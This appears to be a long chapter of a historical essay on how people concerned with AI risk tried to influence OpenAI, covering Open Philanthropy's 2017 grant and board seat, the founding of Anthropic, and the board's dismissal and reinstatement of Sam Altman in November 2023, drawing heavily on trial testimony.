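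Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing the ties at all. In August 2017 it mostly stopped publishing such disclosures, citing the privacy of staff and grantees, and removed most of its earlier ones, but it left this one and a few others in place.

### Hoffman's objection

The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people concluded that Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply, but the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, the OpenAI donor) concluded the opposite in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the money was trivial to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

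He explained in the comments that he was worried about somebody deciding, a year later, where to put resources. That person would see that the main EA funder backed OpenAI and that the other safety groups, which took money from the same funder, had not spoken out against it, and would conclude that the experts agreed. He expected people who already followed AI safety to make up their own minds.

Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the researchers it wanted, so it was unclear why it needed anyone's endorsement. They also pointed out that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so $30 million in cash might help OpenAI considerably. Hoffman replied that in that case Open Philanthropy was materially enlarging an organisation that he thought was making the danger worse. The grant either sped OpenAI up or, if the money made little difference, was mainly an endorsement.

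The commenters were right about the money. Musk had proposed announcing a billion dollars because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In September 2017, during a dispute over control, he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. By then, Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions in donations. In July, Sutskever had planned to expand from 600 specialised processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy them and $5–6 million to run them over the next year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year could have paid for more than half of that. This undercuts Hoffman's inference from the low price but makes the other half of his argument more serious.

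*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has evidence both for and against the endorsement's value to OpenAI. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", so OpenAI's leaders valued their reputation. But earlier that day Musk had complained that the board was very weak and needed highly credible people, even though Karnofsky was on it, so Karnofsky's name did not impress everybody. It would have meant most to people who already took AI risk seriously and might otherwise have worked elsewhere or criticised OpenAI in public.

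Open Philanthropy also wanted an endorsement, expecting its involvement with a leading lab to make safety research look more legitimate. Hoffman fairly calls this "mutual validation." The exchange was not necessarily bad, since AI researchers in 2017 could still easily dismiss the whole subject. But although it benefited the field in general, it harmed anyone who took the grant as a sign that OpenAI was safe.

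It is hard to say how many people joined OpenAI because of the grant. Years later, one commenter on an EA forum defended the grant as probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, but guessed that people with EA motives at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter added that the grant was not the reason most of them worked there. If these guesses are anywhere near right, the people mattered more than the $30 million.

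### What OpenAI would have done without the money

The best-informed defence of the grant came in an anonymous reply to a forum question about how Open Philanthropy had used its board seat. The writer had reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky, but was not neutral, referring to the funder's side as "we". The reply put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is easy to accept because OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier. The writer also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019, and that its first donors might have given more.

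Another commenter was not convinced, because frontier research is partly luck and OpenAI needed an impressive result before its money ran out. The commenter suggested a simple model in which each attempt at a breakthrough costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success. Thirty attempts would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a lab that could already afford a hundred attempts, thirty more would raise the chance only from 63% to 73%. In this model, the effect of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI could find.

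OpenAI could probably have raised enough money without the grant. Brockman reported a "very large appetite" among potential investors in January 2018, and by March four or five large companies were interested in a deal that would cap their returns at fifty times their investment. With those prospects, OpenAI is unlikely to have closed for lack of $10 million a year. It might have had a difficult few months after Musk threatened to stop paying, and would then have taken investors' money sooner. The anonymous writer's account therefore seems the most likely. It implies that the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit slightly longer, and that the money alone did little to speed up AI.

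Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had helped speed up and hype AI, and that this leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it had also set some important precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He considered the grant a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he gives his verdict, but he seems to have meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

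This defence is weakest when it compares OpenAI with a less careful company. The obvious alternative leader in 2017 was DeepMind, whose founders worried about AI at least as much as OpenAI's did. Some third company might have taken OpenAI's place, though, and nobody can know how careful it would have been.

Open Philanthropy's approach to risk was also poorly suited to this grant. Karnofsky told the June 2017 audience that it practised "hits-based giving", a method borrowed from venture capital, in which nine grants in ten may achieve nothing if the tenth achieves enough. This is sensible when the worst a grant can do is waste money, but a grant to a company that builds the dangerous technology can also cause harm, and successes elsewhere are little evidence that this risk was acceptable.

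### What changed while Karnofsky was a director

Open Philanthropy said publicly that it would judge the partnership by whether it had led to concrete changes in OpenAI's activities or in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how well the two organisations agreed about the main risks. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. At that point, it would mainly ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

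The most specific sign that Karnofsky used his position comes from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. According to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who kept Musk informed, Altman said that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though without a firm commitment. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. The account is thirdhand, so the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, Karnofsky tried to use money as leverage rather than relying on persuasion alone.

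OpenAI stayed a nonprofit at first, but probably not because of Karnofsky. Musk had broken off the negotiations two days earlier, and Brockman and Sutskever had already said they would continue with the existing structure. Within six months Altman was working on the capped investment, and OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board. Either the offer came to nothing or $100 million was too little to matter. In July 2017 Sutskever had written that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware, an upper limit a hundred times the offer.

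OpenAI did a lot of alignment research in these years, which was the first cause on Karnofsky's list, but much of it came from people who were already there. In June 2017 he described a new paper whose main authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. They had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The paper appeared about three months after the grant, so the work must have begun before Karnofsky could have had much effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and stayed until 2021. Karnofsky may have helped protect that work or get it more resources, but he did not have to persuade OpenAI to begin it.

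The plans Brockman sent Musk in January 2018 included more effort on safety and trusted policy advice to governments, which fit two of Karnofsky's three causes. They also fit what OpenAI's safety staff wanted and what Brockman thought Musk would like to hear.

People close to the grant have described Karnofsky's influence only in general terms. The anonymous writer said he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher mentioning positive changes that she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Her account may well be true, since directors do much of their work in confidence, but the public has to rely on the people who made the grant for evidence that it worked.

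Karnofsky was also only one of several directors. John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on the nonprofit's tax filings, lists six at the end of 2017: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and OpenAI's chief operating officer. By the end of 2020 there were eight. The hardest test may have come around then. The New York Times cited three unnamed people who said that the researchers who later founded Anthropic had asked the board to push Altman out, and failed, in a passage Simon Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. If so, Karnofsky's partner and her brother were among those leaving in frustration, and he would have struggled to look impartial whichever side he took.

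### Toner's and McCauley's routes to the board

Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021 because the Amodeis had started Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic later hired him, according to a Fortune headline cited in the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*. The three-year grant had ended in 2020, so he stayed on for more than a year after the payments were due to finish. The grant page mentions no right to keep the seat or name a successor. Karnofsky had a formal right to vote while he was on the board, but any successor would need the other directors' agreement.

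On 8 September 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining the board. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman praised her emphasis on safety, and Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's list of directors that autumn. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take his place. The timing and her old job make this inference plausible, but a comment on Loeber's timeline points out that Karnofsky could have recommended her without having any power to install her.

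Altman seems to have had a large say in who joined the board. Zilis, who became a director in 2020, testified at the trial that Altman had invited her (Local News Matters, 2026). So if Karnofsky did propose Toner, who would be supervising Altman, the proposal probably needed Altman's goodwill, which he gave in 2021.

Less is known about how Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, came to the board. She joined in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of the recorded testimony that jurors saw in May 2026. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she believed could resist pressure from investors. Loeber looked for information about how she was appointed and found none. Karnofsky was a director when she arrived and could have supported her. McCauley and Toner both later sat on the advisory board of GovAI, which Open Philanthropy largely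 funded, but that later connection does not establish who proposed her or whether her seat resulted from the grant.

Toner's appointment is therefore the most visible change at OpenAI that plausibly resulted from Karnofsky's seat. Two years later, she and McCauley were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, and both left the board soon afterwards.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Christiano, one of Karnofsky's former housemates, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business.

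## The founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

Near the end of an OpenAI all-staff video meeting in December 2020, Dario Amodei said that he and six colleagues were leaving to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all" in the chat. OpenAI then dropped the seven from the call, cut off their email and remotely locked their laptops. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people, described the scene in The Atlantic in September 2026. 龙 summarises Roose's article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

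Few people worried about AI have had better access to a lab's leaders. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, his sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board. Neuron Makers, an AI history website, lists the others who left with the Amodeis and Clark. Tom Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks. Others soon followed, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine OpenAI employees had joined the Amodeis by June 2021.

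### Why they left

Amodei's public explanation has become blunter over the years. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported only that he had wanted to build a more trusted model. According to The Decoder, he later told an interviewer that he left because he had stopped believing OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He said that anyone who works for a dishonest person ends up contributing to "something bad". In a Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with people they don't trust and whose vision they don't share.

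The terms of the departure may explain why he was so mild at first. Roose reports that the two sides promised not to disparage each other in public. In private, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the Amodeis called Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" (cited in Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). So several of the people who knew Altman best had decided that he should not be in charge of AGI, and then agreed not to criticise him publicly. Someone deciding in 2021 whether to work for OpenAI would not have heard their opinion without knowing one of them personally.

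The distrust went back to 2017. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, trace one early dispute to a presentation by a policy adviser Amodei had hired, on how OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw it as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason, and considered resigning. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

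In early 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did the job badly. Another dispute arose over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer AGI project emerged, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. The most likely way to keep that promise was a merger, so Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not veto one. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had lied to him about it.

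If Amodei was right, the Microsoft dispute was the most serious of these, because Microsoft could block the main way for OpenAI to keep a promise in its charter, which would leave the promise with little force. But he was guessing at what Altman had said in a negotiation.

Some of the grievances were about status. Amodei was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and annoyed that Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter than he had, talked about it on a podcast. He also kept Brockman off the language project against Altman's wishes. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei would try to win arguments by declaring something morally right, which irritated people outside the safety group. According to Hagey and Jin, in early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and said another executive had told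 him so. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

The Amodeis did not see safety and office politics as separate issues in these quarrels. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book, Hao writes that Dario Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously. Habits that might seem ordinary in a Silicon Valley executive, such as telling people what they wanted to hear, therefore looked to him like a danger to humanity. This view is reasonable if one expects a single executive to make decisions about AGI, but it also makes it easy to mistake a personal grievance for a moral one.

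At the trial in May 2026, Altman disagreed with witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony is very close to Amodei's complaint about the promises of 2018. She stayed at OpenAI for years after Amodei left, though she too later founded a competitor.

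### Amodei's conditions for staying

There is little sworn evidence about what Amodei asked for. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's independent directors, Sutskever criticised Altman for taking no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked about this in a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever recalled faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, but said he did not know precisely what they were. His overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

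Sutskever was not a neutral witness, since as chief scientist he would have lost authority if Amodei had taken over research, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. But he had written the memo because he wanted Altman dismissed, and although saying that Altman had driven out a reasonable colleague would have helped his case, he thought instead that Altman had been too slow to say no.

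Two journalistic accounts add other conditions. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman went to Amodei's house towards the end of 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. According to 龙's summary of Roose's account, Amodei also wanted the safety team to be able to veto new product releases. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would push Altman towards a compromise.

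All of these accounts could be true, since Amodei may have asked for different things at different times. But a safety veto would have been a formal right that could have remained after he left, whereas running all research and removing Brockman would mainly have made him more powerful. Altman had ordinary reasons to resist either. If Amodei had reported to the board, he would have been largely outside Altman's control, and one of the directors was Amodei's brother-in-law.

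Amodei also had about as much leverage as an employee can have. When he announced the resignations, people in the meeting wondered who would train GPT-4. Altman let the group go anyway, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 without them. This counts against the assumption Alex Turner later made about Google's irreplaceable staff.

### Colleagues and early investors

In 2019 Amodei had thought about giving up and going to DeepMind. Kaplan suggested taking everyone who cared about safety and starting a company instead. During the talks with Altman, the seven used a private chat channel called BATNA, negotiators' shorthand for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, adds that they used the channel to discuss which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many processors they would need.

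Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, which the group called "The Divorce". The group got terms that one person resigning in protest could not have got. OpenAI gave them a few weeks to recruit the staff they wanted, in exchange for a promise not to poach anyone for the following year. It also let them take some internal research documents.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo about two types of AI company. Market companies, such as OpenAI, hoped to improve the world by selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. His founding plan in 2021 was for a safety lab of about fifty people.

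Anthropic's early funding came largely from people who had supported earlier attempts to make AI safer. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. According to AI Business, the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy; the Center for Emerging Risk Research; and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The round was about four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and slightly more than everything Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk between 2015 and 2020.

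In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had become one of EA's most prominent donors. Anthropic named Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors, and said it had about forty staff. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud.

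Amodei could perhaps have raised the money elsewhere. His team had just built GPT-3, and Schmidt's participation suggests that the company appealed to people outside EA. But in 2021 the company was offering a costly research programme rather than a product, and investors who already worried about AI were more likely to accept that. If the team had needed to persuade ordinary venture capitalists, it might have started selling a product sooner.

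These were investments, unlike the grant to OpenAI. Anthropic's market value was about $1.27 trillion after its first day on the stock exchange in November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. An early backer who kept the shares has a very large financial reason to believe that founding Anthropic was good for the world. The belief may still be right, but such a backer is not an independent judge of it.

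### What the group had achieved inside OpenAI

The founders' account implies that their attempts to influence OpenAI's leaders through personal relationships had failed. They had lost faith in those leaders, and they asked for firmer powers but did not get them. They also reportedly appealed to the board to remove Altman, without success.

They did win some arguments. In 2020, Clark stopped Altman's idea of letting the rapper Kanye West test GPT-3 before its general release. The plan to sell AGI to governments did not go ahead either, but Roose attributes this to Microsoft's arrival, which meant OpenAI no longer needed the money. The group had much less success when a decision affected OpenAI's funding or Altman's control.

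However, Amodei did get his way on what was probably the most important technical decision of those years. Hao's book describes him arguing, after GPT-2, that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once. Some researchers preferred to scale more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. The leaders followed Amodei's advice to scale quickly, which suited their ambitions, but were less patient about delaying release. This was hardly a failure of influence, but it did not do much for safety.

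Most of what has become public concerns honesty, credit and control. A written objection to a particular release, overruled by Altman for commercial reasons, would be better evidence that the approach had failed.

A kinder interpretation is that these people gathered at OpenAI and learned there how to build large models. This fits Dafoe's theory of impact, which emphasizes competence and connections. Anthropic's first funding announcement lists the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences, much of which they did while employed at OpenAI. Their departure also gave OpenAI's board the option of merging with Anthropic. After dismissing Altman in November 2023, the directors briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

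But nobody backed OpenAI in 2017 to produce a competitor, and part of the group already existed. Amodei was living with his sister and Karnofsky before he joined OpenAI. If advocates count both staying and leaving as influence, no outcome could count against them. A better test is whether Anthropic has made sacrifices that OpenAI would not have made, and whether other labs have copied them. Anthropic clearly made one in 2026 when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but Google and OpenAI signed.

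### Whether the founding sped up the race

In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people told Reuters that Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing product. According to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah, OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The story suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have spread so quickly without the rivalry. Hao argues in her book that nobody, including Google, was willing to put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT came out. By these two accounts, people who had left OpenAI over safety helped set off the rush that alarmed them, before they had released a product.

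The timing also suggests a limit to that argument, because OpenAI could not have built ChatGPT from nothing in two weeks. It must already have had the underlying model and much of the product, so the news about Anthropic probably moved the release by weeks or months, not years. OpenAI's release plans from just before it heard the news would help to settle how much difference Anthropic made. The effect was large if OpenAI had intended to wait until late 2023, and small if it was nearly ready to launch anyway.

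Anthropic may also have slowed OpenAI down at first, by taking several of the people best able to train its next model. But two companies now had the skills to build such models, and each had a reason to hurry when the other made progress. This competition has probably had the larger effect, because it would continue even after OpenAI replaced the researchers.

Some of the acceleration had happened before anyone resigned. *Gods and Demons* lists scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (the method behind the backflipping robot) among the safety projects that later helped OpenAI succeed commercially. Anyone who blames Amodei's group for speeding up AI should therefore look at least as hard at its years inside OpenAI. If the seven had stayed, they might well have continued the same work, with Altman deciding when to sell the results.

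OpenAI also lost its most senior advocates for safety. Paul Christiano and Karnofsky left in 2021 too, though neither was a founder of Anthropic. Hao reports that the growing AI safety movement soon refilled OpenAI's safety group, partly because people on EA forums encouraged one another to take jobs at the labs that seemed to need watching most. But few of the new recruits would have reported directly to Altman or known him for years. Amodei might not have been able to stop the rush to release ChatGPT even if he had stayed, but by then he was running the company Altman was trying to beat.

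## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI announced it was dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to people worried about catastrophic risk from AI. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, staff or founders, and no one in that circle had ever held a stronger formal power at an AI company.

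At first, most of what the public learned about the crisis came from unnamed insiders. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, in depositions in 2025 and at the trial in 2026. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the testimony is still the best evidence of what happened.

### What the directors did not know

Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were the board's independent directors. None of them worked at OpenAI. McCauley testified that they had come to doubt what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she sorted the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives.

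The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner learned of from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern", according to courtroom reporting by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she had reasons to help his case, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

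Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, later replied that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. That background makes the silence easier to understand, since few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become famous. But Altman reportedly hurried the release because of Anthropic, and a board responsible for safety would want to know that beforehand.

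Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has described his ownership as temporary and said he had no personal investment in the fund.

Another of her complaints concerned safety procedures. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. McCauley described the same episode and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Their testimony does not settle whether the model missed its review, and nobody has shown that it was dangerous. But directors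 who cannot test a model themselves depend on checks like this one and on honest reports about them.

### The count of votes

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition he would not call this planning, because removing Altman had not been feasible. He was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

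That happened in 2023, when Zilis, Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board. The six remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Press reports from the time of the crisis, summarised by Willison, describe more than a year of fighting over this and other matters. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, and the other three directors were independent. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the independents needed Sutskever's.

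They nearly lost the chance when Sutskever and Altman discussed removing Toner from the board. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues had published a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude. Sutskever thought this was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at least at one point he supported removing her. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner should resign. That director said she never suggested this.

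Without Toner, the three company directors would have outnumbered the independents three to two and could have chosen the replacements. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued during the crisis that Altman wanted a permanent majority and was using the paper as a pretext. Gwern inferred this from the vote count and had no special knowledge of Altman's intentions. A chief executive could also be sincerely annoyed when a director praises a competitor in print. Whatever Altman's motive was, the independents had good reason to hurry, because their majority depended on Sutskever, who had recently been willing to remove one of them.

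### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her about his concerns. They had not spoken often that year. He talked to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

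Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He expected that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear."

Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and many of the claims, including accounts of how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs and what the company's general counsel had supposedly thought about the safety review. Sutskever did not check any of these accounts with the people concerned. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked why not, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. His memo suggested that the directors speak to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

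This was poor preparation for such a large decision. Fifty pages of examples provide much less independent support than they seem to if the memo rests mostly on one colleague, and Murati had her own quarrels with Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself. She objected to constant panic and changing priorities, and wrote that Altman did not mind how the company reached $100 million in revenue as long as it did.

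But the directors also had their own experience of the ChatGPT launch, and one of them knew that she had not called for Toner's resignation. Murati had also spoken to them directly, as New York Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) revealed the following March. Sutskever's testimony is credible partly because it went against his interests. He confirmed that he had considered Altman a liar, although he still owned a large stake in OpenAI and believed that the company was probably paying for his lawyers.

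### From the dismissal to the return

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side of the story, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. The next day they announced the decision and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then resigned from the company.

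Sutskever had worked with many of the staff for years, but he wrongly expected them not to feel strongly either way. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman and his colleagues, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Meanwhile, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

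The executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That view is defensible for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to stay in business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with it, but he did not agree that weekend. Toner was also speaking to people who had spent years building the company, and she had not given them any example of what Altman had done.

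Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. He wrote that he was willing to walk away if that would help, but also that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected a compromise D'Angelo was trying to arrange. The messages indicate that Murati had already rehired Altman while she was interim chief executive. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things were "directionally very bad". The directors were sure of their decision and wanted somebody else in charge that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, whom Murati called "rando twitch guy".

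By Monday Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed three days after helping to dismiss Altman. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever signed to try to save the company from destruction.

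Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined. The old directors had lost control of the company, but Altman still needed their votes to return. In exchange for those votes, he agreed to an investigation and went without a board seat until the following March.

### Why the right to dismiss Altman was not enough

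The directors had the legal power to fire Altman. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. But to keep OpenAI running, the directors also needed several hundred people to work under a different chief executive, and they could not legally force them to.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a salary, colleagues and access to enough computing power to train large models. Nadella offered to replace all three, with Altman still in charge. Signing the letter also carried little risk, because if enough people signed, the directors would probably give in and nobody would have to leave. Fewer employees would therefore have moved to Microsoft than the 750 who signed. The directors could have waited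 to see how many left, but if even the few hundred most experienced people had gone, OpenAI would have struggled to train its next model.

Employees also had money at stake. Many expected to sell some of their shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal in doubt. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) puts Sutskever's vested shares at $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman. This seems too high, since it would have been nearly 5% of the company. Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, which was less than 1% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Unless he had since sold most of his shares, his 2023 stake was probably worth between several hundred million and a billion dollars. He said he had not worried about losing it.

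Some people had reasons other than money to support Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, testified that she had thought it was the best way to stop the company from disintegrating. Murati told the court that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone who cared about safety could reasonably prefer Altman running OpenAI to Altman leading the same researchers at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss him.

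Nadella had his own reasons for making the offer, since Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and sold products built on its models. He testified that when he heard people talking about starting a new company, he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". During the crisis he reassured the public that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered access to its models and sold products that used them. Zilis found this terrifying because to her it meant complete control. In 2019 Dario Amodei had worried that Microsoft might obtain a veto over a merger. Four years later Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it could put enough pressure on OpenAI to get the decision reversed.

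By Monday, The Information reported, other investors were complaining and customers were looking at alternatives. The directors' vague announcement led to many conspiracy theories, and hundreds of employees publicly posted hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Most outsiders saw Altman as a popular chief executive whose board would not explain what he had done.

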